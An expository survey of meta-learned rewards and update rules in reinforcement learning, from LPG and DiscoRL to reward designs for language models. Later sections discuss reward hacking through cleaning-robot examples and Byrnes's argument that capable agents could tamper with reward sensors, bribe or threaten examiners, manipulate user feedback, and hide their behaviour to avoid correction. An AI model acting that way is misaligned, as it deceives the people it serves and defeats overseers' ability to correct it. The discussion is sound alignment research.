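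*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to learn parts of a training algorithm, such as optimisers and policy update rules. The researchers trained neural networks by evolution or meta-gradient, copied these into new networks or short formulas, and asked a language model to propose code. They used meta-gradients for only one component and evolution for the others, so the study doesn't show which of the two is better. However, they cite earlier work in which evolution often found better algorithms.

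The study didn't include reward functions, but some of its findings probably carry over:

- **Language models found good algorithms from few trials, provided that they started from a good one.** For a reward, a count-based bonus could be the starting point. Such searches typically test tens of candidates. Testing 30 rewards on 30 new agents each would take 900 lifetimes, fewer than the 2,048 that the meta-gradient used in Key-Box.
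- **Training a new network to copy a learned one sometimes improved it.** The copying needed no further experience, because the researchers generated artificial inputs. A reward network that depends on a whole lifetime would need realistic artificial histories, which are harder to produce.
- **Short formulas were a poor substitute for recurrent networks or for algorithms with many inputs.** The lifetime reward functions are recurrent and take the full history as input, so a readable formula for them seems unlikely. A simpler reward, like the twelve numbers in Metoyer's search, needs no such translation.

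Ordinary reinforcement learning is a further option, as the robot-arm study showed.

### Using the gradient to improve the policy

A gradient through intrinsically rewarded updates can also train the policy itself. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, start with several fixed intrinsic rewards, which encourage an agent to spread out through its environment. They make one copy of a base policy for each reward and update each copy $N$ times on its own reward. They then measure the extrinsic policy gradient of each updated copy and send it back to the base policy $\theta_0$:

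$$\nabla_{\theta_0} J^{\text{ex}}(\theta_N) = \left[\prod_{j=0}^{N-1} \big(I + \alpha \nabla^2 J^{\text{in}}(\theta_j)\big)\right] \nabla_{\theta_N} J^{\text{ex}}(\theta_N)$$

Each factor accounts for one intrinsic update. The base policy then takes a limited step along a weighted sum of these gradients, where copies that earn more extrinsic reward get more weight. This helps when extrinsic reward is so rare that the base policy's own gradient is almost zero, because a copy that has explored further may find some reward.

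The base policy learns to be a good starting point for updates, so it may not be a good policy itself. Cho and Tran illustrate this with a two-parameter policy whose extrinsic reward is highest at (0, 0) and whose intrinsic reward is highest at (0, −2). If each intrinsic update covers a tenth of the remaining distance to (0, −2), the best starting point for five updates is about (0, 1.39), because the updates then end at (0, 0). The algorithm's final output is therefore an updated copy of the base policy.

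With five updates per copy, the method outperformed other exploration methods in tasks with sparse rewards, and reached optimal performance in the discrete environments and near-optimal in the continuous ones. But the gradient is biased, and the method can find an optimal policy only if $N$ updates on one of the given rewards can reach it from some starting point. Each step of the base policy also requires $N+1$ batches of experience for every intrinsic reward. The intrinsic rewards never change, so everything the method learns about the task is stored in the policy.

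## When is knowledge better kept in a policy or a learning rule than in a reward?

Cho and Tran's method stores what it learns in a policy, as MAML and RL² do. Other researchers store it in the update rule. The best choice depends on the kind of knowledge. In Random ABC, for example, object B is never worth visiting. A policy can encode this as a habit of walking past B, which helps from the first episode but fails if the controls are rearranged. A reward function can encode it as a penalty for reaching B. A new agent may still walk into B a few times before the penalty changes its behaviour, but the penalty also works for agents with different controls. An update rule can encode it only if the rule's inputs identify B. Those of the best-known learned rules don't, because the designers deliberately excluded the agent's observations.

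| | Policy | Reward function | Update rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Any behaviour that the agent's network can produce | Which outcomes to reinforce, and when in a lifetime | How to change the agent after any experience, including what it should predict |
| When it affects behaviour | From the first action | After some updates | After some updates |
| What must stay the same | Observations, actions and usually the network | The features that the reward function reads, and which of them matter | The outputs that the rule reads from the agent |

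### RL² with a fixed way of learning

The policy and the reward are more closely related than the table suggests. Zheng and colleagues describe their method as an instance of RL² with its parameters split in two. To see why, write RL² as a network with trained weights $w$ and a memory $m$:

$$a_t \sim \pi_w(\cdot \mid s_t, m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = F_w(m_t, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest piece of experience, and only $m$ changes during a lifetime. The reward method has the same form if one counts the policy parameters $\theta$ as part of the memory, next to the recurrent state $h$ of the reward network:

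$$m_t = (\theta_t, h_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, g(\theta_t, r_\eta), \qquad h_{t+1} = H_\eta(h_t, x_t)$$

The outer loop in RL² can choose any memory update $F_w$ that the network can represent, while in the reward method it can choose only $\eta$. There, the ordinary policy gradient $g$ updates $\theta$ from a random starting value $\theta_0$, and the agent chooses its actions from $\theta$ without access to $h$.

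This makes the agent slower. RL² can switch to blue after a single −1 from the red box. An agent that starts with equal probabilities for the three options and learns with a step size of 0.1 needs about 48 updates to reach a 90% probability of blue, even if it opens blue and receives the largest possible intrinsic reward every time. RL² did better overall in Zheng and colleagues' tests, and they accept that the split may bring no benefit as long as the agent's controls and learning algorithm stay the same.

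In return, a designer can replace the agent and keep the reward, as the transfer tests showed. In RL², the same weights handle walking, remembering and choosing, so nobody can extract the knowledge about the boxes and give it to a Q-learning agent. The fixed policy-gradient update is also a partial safeguard. On a task unlike any in training, it still tends to raise the intrinsic return, whereas $F_w$ may change the memory in a way that makes no sense there. But this helps only if the intrinsic reward still makes sense on that task.

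RL² needs varied training to do well on new tasks. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* tests an RL² variant in ColorGrid, a 9×9 world where every cell has its own reward and the researchers can shuffle the layout. The agent had six episodes to find the best cell. Its results on new tasks improved when the researchers added either layouts or reward functions to the training set, but it needed many of both to do as well on new tasks as on the training tasks. The researchers argue that environments are becoming easy to generate, while anticipating every objective remains hard. A learned reward has the same difficulty, because its outer loop also needs the designer's reward for every training task.

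### What a rule can change

A policy-gradient update multiplies the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for each action by a weight $w_t$. In the simplest version, $w_t$ is the return, which is a sum of rewards, so a learned reward changes the weights by changing the terms of that sum. A learned update rule can output the weights directly.

At first this looks like no great difference, because a suitable reward could produce any weights one likes:

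$$r_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma w_{t+1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = w_t$$

The terms cancel, as they do for potential-based bonuses, if the weight is zero after the last step. But the reward for one action now depends on the weight of the next action, which the agent hasn't taken yet. A rule that processes each batch backwards after it ends avoids this problem.

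A learned rule can also change what the agent predicts. When an actor-critic agent trains on an intrinsic reward, its value function always estimates the discounted sum of future intrinsic rewards, however the outer loop has shaped them. A learned rule can also set how the prediction targets are formed. For example, it can bootstrap, which means using a later prediction as part of the target for an earlier one, as Q-learning does in a fixed way.

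An update rule with access to the full history could compute an intrinsic reward internally and then apply the policy gradient to it. A sufficiently general update rule can therefore do anything that a learned reward can do, but the outer loop has more to learn.

### Learned Policy Gradient

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained a rule of this kind in the same year as the lifetime reward study. Six of the seven researchers worked on both. Their agent outputs a policy and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. After every 20 steps, a recurrent network called LPG (Learned Policy Gradient) reads the batch from the last step to the first. For each step it receives the reward, a signal for the end of an episode, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the vectors $y$ before and after the step. It outputs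 a weight $\hat\pi$ for the action and a target $\hat y$ for the prediction:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \hat\pi\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s) \,\|\, \hat y\big)$$

The first term is a policy gradient with a learned weight. The second moves the prediction towards its target. Initially, $y$ has no useful meaning, and the outer loop has to learn a use for it.

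Oh and colleagues trained the rule by truncated meta-gradient on 15 small environments, mostly grid worlds. It beat A2C on most of them. The predictions $y$ came to resemble a value function, although the training did not require this. A small network could recover true state values from $y$ for several discount factors.

A version that learned only the weight $\hat\pi$ and used an ordinary value function did much worse. A learned reward similarly leaves the form of the value function fixed, so it may miss some of what a full rule can gain. This is only weak evidence, because that version didn't learn a reward.

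The researchers then used the finished rule to train agents on Atari games, which were not among the rule's training environments. The agents beat human players on 14 games but did worse than A2C overall. They beat humans on more games as the researchers added training environments for the rule, and simple chains of states with delayed rewards helped most.

Unlike the lifetime reward method, LPG optimizes the return at the end of a lifetime. Its objective doesn't count reward lost along the way, so LPG isn't trained to limit how much reward is lost to exploration.

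### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea on a far larger scale in DiscoRL, which they published in *Nature*. A detailed summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, lists five outputs for each agent:

- a policy $\pi(s)$;
- a prediction $y(s)$ for each observation and a prediction $z(s,a)$ for each action, both without a preset meaning;
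- an ordinary estimate of action values, $q(s,a)$;
- an auxiliary prediction about the policy, $p(s,a)$.

The meta-network, which is the learned rule, reads these outputs over a short stretch of experience, together with the rewards and the ends of episodes. Like LPG, it works backwards. It then outputs targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$, and the agent reduces its distance from them:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat\pi, \pi_\theta) + D(\hat y, y_\theta) + D(\hat z, z_\theta) + L_{\text{aux}}\big]$$

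The last term trains the action values and the auxiliary prediction toward hand-designed targets. LPG outputs one number to adjust the chosen action, whereas this network outputs a target for the whole policy.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is a useless learning rule. A large population of agents trains with it, each in its own environment. The outer loop estimates how well the updated agents perform, then adjusts the meta-network using a meta-gradient computed through a window of several updates. Mixed-mode differentiation and other techniques let the calculation fit into memory.

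They trained two rules. Disco57 learned from the 57 Atari games, and Disco103 from those games plus two further collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. On Atari, according to the summary, Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86, higher than any published rule designed by people. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores. Researchers usually express Atari scores relative to a human player, in which case 13.86 would be almost 14 times human performance. The summary gives these results for the other benchmarks:

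| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| ProcGen | New to the rule; better than published methods | Used in training; better than Disco57 |
| Crafter | New; competitive | New; human-level |
| NetHack | New; third place on a 2021 competition's leaderboard | New; better than Disco57 |
| Sokoban | New; below Disco103 | New; close to MuZero, the best method |

The new benchmarks have very different observations and actions from the training games, so the rule transferred much more widely than any meta-gradient reward has been shown to. It also worked for agents with more parameters and more data than the agents used to train it.

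Disco103 matched Disco57 on Atari and beat it everywhere else. Oh and colleagues conclude that performance improves with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments, and with the total amount of experience. Comparing the two rules can't separate these causes, because Disco103 also used nearly twice the computing time. According to the summary, Disco57 trained with 128 agents on 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours, and Disco103 with 206 agents on 2,048 cores for 60 hours. Some of the gain may therefore have come from more training rather than more variety.

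### Does a better rule explore better?

The lifetime rewards were most impressive at exploration, but a strong update rule might make them unnecessary. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested the released Disco103 rule in small environments, including DeepSea. In the standard version of DeepSea, an agent must choose correctly at each of $N$ steps to reach a reward. An agent that moves at random succeeds about once in $2^N$ episodes, or once in 4,096 for $N = 12$.

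Disco103 explored no deeper than A2C and DQN (a Q-learning agent with a neural network), two much older methods. At depth 12, it solved the task in 12 of 15 runs, while A2C and DQN each solved it in 11. At greater depths, none of the three solved it in most runs. In a separate test at depth 12, A2C found the reward within 12,000 episodes in all 15 runs and Disco103 in only 11. This is likely because the rule has no access to observations. It can distinguish a new place from a familiar one only if the agent's predictions differ between them, so it has no direct way to encourage the kind of search that the learned reward produced in Empty Rooms.

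Like the reward network in the grid worlds, Disco103 has a memory that lasts for a whole lifetime. Luo tested the memory's effect by resetting it to zero after every update. In Catch, a simple game with a falling ball and a paddle, agents with the normal memory learned well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. Agents whose memory was reset learned well only with factors from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore helps the rule cope with very small rewards. This is knowledge about the conditions of learning, which is different from knowing that object A has turned out better than object C.

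The memory was less important when the task changed partway through a lifetime. After Luo reversed what the agents saw, those with a frozen memory ended with a score of 1.000, those with a live one with 0.992, and A2C with 0.326. In another test, Luo reversed the effects of the actions. When the stores of past experience that Disco103 and DQN learn from differed in capacity, Disco103 seemed to recover much faster, leading by 0.516 in average performance after the change. When Luo gave the stores the same capacity, Disco103 trailed by 0.090. Fast recovery alone is therefore poor evidence of what knowledge a learned component holds, so the quick recoveries in Non-stationary ABC should also be treated with caution.

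### How much variety does a rule need?

If varied environments make better learning rules, a computer could perhaps generate unlimited environments. *GREMLIN* tests this with games made from random neural networks. One network takes a state of 32 numbers and one of four actions, and outputs the next state. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent's action matches the one output by a second network, and the other half is a third network's score for the new state. Every episode lasts 128 steps. The researcher kept games in which a DQN-like agent could beat simple patterns of actions, and chose sixteen of them for training.

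The procedure follows DiscoRL's on a smaller scale, with lifetimes of at most 1 million steps. Training took 224.8 million steps, while DiscoRL needed about 34 billion to reach its best Atari rule, roughly 150 times as many. The mix of lifetimes suggests that the rule trained on about 700 agents, fewer than the reward function did in any of the four grid worlds.

New agents then trained with the finished rule for 4 million steps, four times as long as the longest training lifetime. They outscored agents with the untrained rule on all 26 games: the sixteen training games, four held-out games of the same type and six that people had designed. DQN still beat the trained rule on every training game, three of the four held-out games and all six human-designed ones. Average returns on those six were:

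| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The averages hide large differences between agents. On Space Invaders, three GREMLIN agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN, while the other two scored 19 and 34, well below the untrained rule. Disco103 also scored below DQN on four of the six games. These agents were small, and for the four Atari games they read the console's memory instead of the screen, so their scores don't contradict the *Nature* results, but they show that a rule's lead over older methods can depend on the agent and the training budget.

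Within the generated family, sixteen games seem to have been enough. New agents closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN on the held-out games, compared with 88% on the randomly chosen training games. The weaker results on human-designed games could come from too little variety, too little training or both, and we can't tell which from a single training run. The generated games do lack some of what the human-designed games require. For example, they give informative rewards at every step, whereas in Acrobot the agent has to build up momentum long before it reaches the goal. LPG's gain from chains with delayed rewards suggests that such gaps matter. A useful next experiment, proposed in the study, would compare a fixed set of games with a constant supply of new ones, for the same amount of training.

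### Does this success carry over to rewards?

DiscoRL shows that, with enough hardware, researchers can differentiate through the updates of large agents in complex games and get a meta-gradient good enough to train a complicated network. A learned reward uses the same kind of derivative, so neither memory nor noise makes it impossible to learn one at a larger scale.

It is harder for a reward function to benefit from varied environments than for a learning rule. A lesson about how to spread credit over earlier actions applies in all 103 of Disco103's environments, so each one adds evidence about it. A reward function like the one in Random ABC has to learn which things are worth pursuing, and that differs from game to game. More games would give it more to learn, with less evidence about each. Disco103 used 206 agents, two per environment at any time, whereas the lifetime reward method trained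 64 agents at once on variations of a single grid world. A reward function could avoid this problem by responding only to general features such as novelty, but it would then lose the specific knowledge that made it useful in the grid worlds.

No published experiment seems to have trained a reward and a full update rule by meta-gradient on the same tasks. Goldie and colleagues complain of a severe lack of comparisons even between different ways of learning an algorithm. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, the robot-arm study, comes closest to a direct test, and in it a learned advantage function did slightly better than a learned reward. The comparison is fair because the outer loop makes no assumption about how the agent uses the network's output, so the researchers could swap one for the other without changing the training procedure. But the study didn't use a meta-gradient, and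 an advantage function replaces only the weights in the update, not its form.

On present evidence, knowledge is better kept in a policy when the agent's controls stay the same and it has to perform well from the start. It is better kept in a learning rule when the tasks have little in common except that an agent can learn them from reward. The case for a reward is strongest when many tasks share a world and its regularities but the agents that learn in it may change.

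A designer can store knowledge in more than one of these places. DiscoRL's network takes rewards as an input, whatever their source, so a learned reward function could supply them. The reward function would store facts about a particular world, and the update rule would store a faster way to learn from them. Zheng and colleagues recommended combining different stores of knowledge in 2020, but none of these later studies tested this combination.

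## What if the designer's own reward is incomplete or wrong?

A person has to choose the score that the outer loop tries to raise, whether the loop trains a reward function, a policy or an update rule. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) compares a badly chosen reward to King Midas's wish that everything he touches turn to gold. The genie grants the wish exactly as stated, and Midas loses his food and his daughter. Van Roy calls the king's mistake reward misspecification and the harmful result reward hacking.

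In a two-level scheme, the designer can misspecify either the reward that trains the agent or the score that the outer loop uses to evaluate the agent. The outer loop can correct a wrong reward, because an agent trained on it scores badly. But the outer loop has nothing to check the score against, so if the score is wrong, it learns a reward that trains the agent toward the wrong goal.

### A robot that cleans a floor

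Suppose a designer wants a robot to clean a floor of ten tiles. The extrinsic reward is 1 for every tile that is clean at the end of an episode. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of $\eta$ for every unit of dust the robot picks up. If the robot sweeps, it picks up 8 units and leaves 8 tiles clean. If it keeps dumping the dust and collecting it again, it picks up 40 units and leaves no tile clean. Two sizes of bonus lead to these results:

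| Bonus $\eta$ | Training return from sweeping | Training return from dumping | The robot learns to | Extrinsic return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 20 | dump | 0 |
| 0.1 | 8.8 | 4 | sweep | 8 |

An outer loop that tries both values will keep the smaller one. In Boxes, the same kind of check eliminated the rewards that made agents play with boxes instead of eating.

Now suppose there is no bonus, but the extrinsic reward comes from a ceiling camera that counts tiles that look clean. Sweeping still scores 8, but pulling a rug over the whole floor scores 10 and cleans nothing. The outer loop will favour an intrinsic reward that leads robots to use the rug, because no measurement distinguishes a clean tile from a covered one.

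Training on a learned reward can be worse than training on the camera's count alone. A new robot that trains directly on the count may learn to sweep and never discover the trick with the rug. But if an earlier robot has discovered it, the learned reward can pass the trick on to every later robot, just as the reward in Key-Box passed on the use of the key.

An incomplete score is harder to notice than a wrong one. Suppose the designer counts clean tiles correctly but forgets to count broken vases, and the training reward happens to include a penalty for breaking them. If driving carefully makes the robot clean one fewer tile per episode, the outer loop will remove the penalty.

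### Learning how far to trust a hint

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, built a method for the first kind of mistake. A designer supplies the extrinsic reward, which they call the primary reward, and an auxiliary reward that hints at how to do the task. The method learns how to combine the two. Its objective is

$$\max_{\eta,\,\gamma_{\text{in}}} \; J\big(\theta^*(\eta,\gamma_{\text{in}})\big) - \lambda\,\gamma_{\text{in}}$$

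Here $\theta^*$ is the policy that the agent ends up with if it learns from the combined reward with discount factor $\gamma_{\text{in}}$, and $J$ is that policy's extrinsic return. In the experiments, the combined reward is

$$r_\eta(s,a) = \eta_1(s,a) + \eta_2(s)\, r^{\text{ex}}(s,a) + \eta_3(s)\, r^{\text{aux}}(s,a)$$

The weight $\eta_3(s)$ sets how much the hint counts in state $s$. It can fall to zero, or below zero if the hint is misleading. The first term lets the method add a reward of its own.

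The term $-\lambda\gamma_{\text{in}}$ favours rewards that still lead to a good policy when the agent looks only a short way ahead. Without it, the method might ignore a good hint, because an agent that eventually finds the best policy without the hint gets the same $J$. The term also distinguishes useful rewards from those that are only frequent, such as −1 in every state except the goal, which can't teach a short-sighted agent which way to go.

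The method, called BARFI, uses the gradient at the end of learning, as in bilevel theory. It replaces the large matrix inverse with a series of matrix-vector products, so its memory use grows only linearly with the number of parameters. Each round of policy learning starts from the previous round's policy. BARFI therefore trains its reward alongside one continuing agent, as LIRPG does, instead of training it to help new agents learning from scratch.

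Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI with good and bad hints on two standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and the hints reward actions that match a known good policy or a known bad one. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. One hint rewards that strategy, and the other merely rewards speed. The average returns were:

| How the rewards are combined | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, speed hint |
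|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simple sum | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based bonus | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With a good hint, BARFI did no better than simply adding the two rewards, and on CartPole it did slightly worse. With the bad hint on CartPole, adding the rewards failed completely, while BARFI lost little performance.

The potential-based bonus failed with the good hint and succeeded with the bad one. This happened because the hints depend on actions, which the guarantee of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover. Gupta and colleagues used the hint as if it were a potential, so most terms cancel in the return that follows an action:

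$$\sum_{j \ge t} \gamma^{j-t}\big[\gamma\, r^{\text{aux}}(s_{j+1},a_{j+1}) - r^{\text{aux}}(s_j,a_j)\big] = -\,r^{\text{aux}}(s_t,a_t)$$

This holds if the hint is zero after the last step. The return after each recommended action therefore falls by the size of the hint, so a policy gradient steers the agent away from both good and bad advice.

In a small grid world, the designer gave a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a bonus of 50 for entering the central cell, which was meant to mark progress. An agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by circling around the centre. BARFI learned a negative weight for the bonus, and its agents reached the goal.

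A test on the simulated robot HalfCheetah shows the limit of the method. The extrinsic reward was for moving forward, and the auxiliary reward penalized the force applied at the joints. When Gupta and colleagues quadrupled the penalty, only BARFI and a variant that differentiates through every policy update made progress. This is a success if the penalty was only a hint about how to run, but a failure if the designer was worried about wearing out the motors, because the outer objective counts only forward movement. Gupta and colleagues call an auxiliary reward misspecified when adding it to the primary reward changes which policy is best, so their definition assumes the primary reward is always right.

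### Letting users correct the reward

If a designer can't write down the right measure in advance, perhaps the people who use the system can supply it as they go. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose something like this for future agents that learn mainly from their own experience. They object to training an agent on an expert's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its effects, because the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as a person's report of whether a cake tasted good rather than an expert's judgment of the recipe.

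There are many grounded signals, such as costs, exam results and heart rates, but no single one captures what every user wants. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user later reports dissatisfaction, the network adjusts the combination.

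They describe this as a two-level optimisation, with user feedback at the top and grounded signals below, and call the lower reward intrinsic in a footnote. In the terms used for the grid worlds, satisfaction is the extrinsic reward, and the mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps is the learned intrinsic reward. The approach is attractive because a little feedback could direct a lot of learning, but the proposal is a sketch of a few paragraphs, without an algorithm or an experiment. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog essay, criticises the proposal for leaving open which signal should dominate when two conflict.

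### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the plan would fail dangerously with very capable agents. The first problem is that an agent could manipulate the signals that determine its reward. If the reward depends on steps recorded by a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on a Spanish exam, the agent could bribe or threaten the examiner.

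User feedback is supposed to catch such behaviour. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver imagines a system making so many paperclips that people become distressed. He suggests that their distress would lead the system to adopt a different combination of signals, but adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes points out that an agent can also get good feedback by forcing or manipulating people into giving it.

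Byrnes then considers the two-level version, where the outer level might choose weights for 100 real-world measurements. He argues that every possible choice of weights would lead a powerful agent to do harm, so a clever way of choosing them doesn't help.

Manipulated feedback resembles the rug example, since the score no longer measures what the designer wants. The argument about the 100 weights adds a problem that the cleaning robot didn't have. It would apply even if the feedback were perfect, because an outer loop can only find the best reward among the candidates it has. Byrnes supports the claim that all of these candidates are bad with examples and general reasoning, but doesn't prove it. A richer reward network might contain better candidates, though he expects any reward written down in detail to have its own loopholes.

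Even with the two levels separated, the outer loop could select for manipulation over many updates without anyone having rewarded the agent for it. An agent that trains only on heart rate, sleep and steps gains nothing directly from a flattering report by the user. But the outer loop still strengthens whatever reward came before good feedback, including one that happened to make an agent pressure its user.

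Byrnes also doubts that correcting the reward after the fact will keep working. A designer who sees bad behaviour normally changes the reward and trains the agent again. An agent that plans well enough could foresee this, treat it as an obstacle and hide what it is doing. The meta-gradient experiments exclude this problem because their agents can move around a grid or swing a robot's arm, but can't reach the program that computes the extrinsic reward or the one that updates $\eta$. Silver and Sutton want agents that act in the same world as the people who score them, so results from grid worlds are weak evidence of whether the scheme would be safe there.

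Sutton replied to Byrnes on the social network X, but no fuller technical answer from either author seems to have followed. Sutton has also questioned the goal that the objection takes for granted. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary of a panel discussion, *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that strict control over the objectives of AI agents may be neither essential nor advisable. This argument is about whose goals should count. It doesn't show how to make an agent pursue a user's goals, which the two-level proposal was supposed to do.

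### Correct answers and tidy formatting

Language models already train on mixtures of rewards. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). For mathematics problems, a program called a verifier can check the final answer and provide an extrinsic reward of 1 or 0.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use the same distinction as the lifetime experiments. They call correctness extrinsic. They call a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags intrinsic, because it helps the model satisfy the verifier. To encourage shorter reasoning, they discount only the extrinsic part:

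$$R = \gamma^{K} r^{\text{correct}} + r^{\text{format}}$$

A small change to $\gamma$ can change which behavior gets the higher reward. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens, and a wrong answer gets zero. Suppose also that a model can reason for 400 tokens and be right 90% of the time, or for 100 tokens and be right 60% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the average reward is 0.60 for the long answers and 0.54 for the short ones. With $\gamma = 0.998$, it is 0.40 for the long answers and 0.49 for the short ones, so the less accurate behavior gets the higher reward.

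Ayoub and colleagues guard against this by checking accuracy without the discount. They lower $\gamma$ as far below 1 as they can without hurting accuracy on the training problems. In effect, they run the outer loop by hand, adjusting a single number. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then used 170 tokens on average instead of 218, with accuracy unchanged at 91.1%.

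Both parts of this reward are hand-designed. The researchers used the same formula to train four models but chose the discount separately for each model and dataset. Nothing learned in training one model changed the formula, so the reward carried no knowledge to the next.

### Paying for novelty only when the answer is right

A common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has a model write several answers to each question and scores each answer relative to the group. If all of them are correct, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, add a bonus for correct answers that differ from earlier ones:

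$$r^{\text{in}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times \big(1 - \text{similarity to the closest earlier answer}\big)$$

A correct answer with a similarity of 0.9 to its nearest predecessor gets 0.1, and one with a similarity of 0.4 gets 0.6. A wrong answer gets nothing, however original it is. This hand-written condition does what the outer loop did in Boxes.

On six mathematics benchmarks, the bonus raised a small Qwen3 model's average accuracy from 47.1% to 51.1%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 66.4% to 70.6%. The full method, which also restarts hard problems from promising partial solutions, reached 52.0% and 73.2%. With a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the full method raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

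The condition is only as reliable as the verifier, which normally checks just the final answer. A faulty argument that reaches the right number by luck will often look unlike any earlier answer, so it can earn a larger bonus than a sound but familiar argument. The novelty formula is also designed by hand. Hu and colleagues applied it again to the second model and carried over no learned reward.

### Training without a verifier

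Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, remove the extrinsic reward from training altogether. For each answer the model writes, they compute how strongly its parameters would change if it trained to make that answer more probable. Answers that would change the model least get the highest reward, on the theory that they fit best with what it already knows. The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems and compared the results, in percent, with those of other rewards:

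| Reward in training | Mathematics, 3B | Mathematics, 7B | Broad knowledge, 3B | Broad knowledge, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.3 | 42.6 | 36.9 | 47.2 |
| Correct answers | 59.2 | 67.1 | 38.2 | 43.2 |
| The model's confidence (INTUITOR) | 57.1 | 66.5 | 24.5 | 43.0 |
| Small parameter change | 59.1 | 69.8 | 32.7 | 43.1 |

In mathematics, training with the new reward worked as well as or better than training on correct answers, even though the reward contains no information about which answers are right. This may be partly because the models could already do much of the mathematics but didn't show it. The 7B model initially scored below the 3B model, which suggests that it scored low for some reason other than missing knowledge. On the broad knowledge test, the 3B model got worse after training with the new reward and slightly better after training on correct answers.

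A model could also increase its reward by writing longer answers. The raw measure averages over tokens, whose effects on the parameters partly cancel, so it shrinks as an answer gets longer, and a smaller value meant a higher reward. It fell from about 180 for answers of 250 tokens to about 90 for answers of 1,000. Without a correction, answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Wen and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the measure by the square root of the length.

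The training reward could not have revealed the fall in accuracy. Wen and colleagues rank the answers to each question and space their rewards evenly from −1 to 1, so the average reward is always 0, whether the answers are right or wrong. Only tests with known answers could show the problem. Training without a verifier therefore still depends on an extrinsic measure, if only so that researchers can check whether their reward works. This reward is also designed by hand, and the two model sizes shared only its formula.

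### Learning a reward from examples

Many language models train on learned rewards, usually fitted to people's preferences. *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the reward according to how well the model trained on it performs, using a set of good examples in place of a verifier. The inner loop trains a model by policy gradient on a reward for coming close to the examples. The outer loop adjusts that reward so that the trained model gives the examples a high probability.

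In a simple case, one can solve the problem on paper. Suppose the examples $y$ vary around their mean with variance $\sigma^2$, and the model's outputs $\hat y$ have a variance $s^2$ that training can change. The reward is $-u(\hat y - y)^2$, plus an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda$ for varied outputs. Once the model has the right mean, the part of the inner objective that depends on $s^2$ is

$$-u\,s^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log s^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s^2 = \frac{\lambda}{2u}$$

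The examples are most probable when $s^2 = \sigma^2$, so the best reward has a penalty weight of $u = \lambda/(2\sigma^2)$. The noisier the examples are, the less the reward should penalise the model for missing any one of them. With $\lambda = 1$, the best weight is 2 when the variance is 0.25 and 0.125 when the variance is 4.

Benechehab and colleagues derived their reward by assuming a linear model, but they also used it to train a neural network on artificial data. The network fitted the data as well as one trained in the standard way and matched the data's mean and variance sooner. However, the researchers calculated this reward from noise they had put into the data themselves. For more realistic problems, they learned the reward by gradient and tested this method on classifying rows of tables and on models that predict an environment's behaviour, not on language models.

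The outer measure here is the probability the model assigns to the examples, so the examples have to be right. If one in ten contains the same mistake, a flexible model scores best when it makes that mistake a tenth of the time, and the outer loop will adjust the reward toward one that trains the model to do so.
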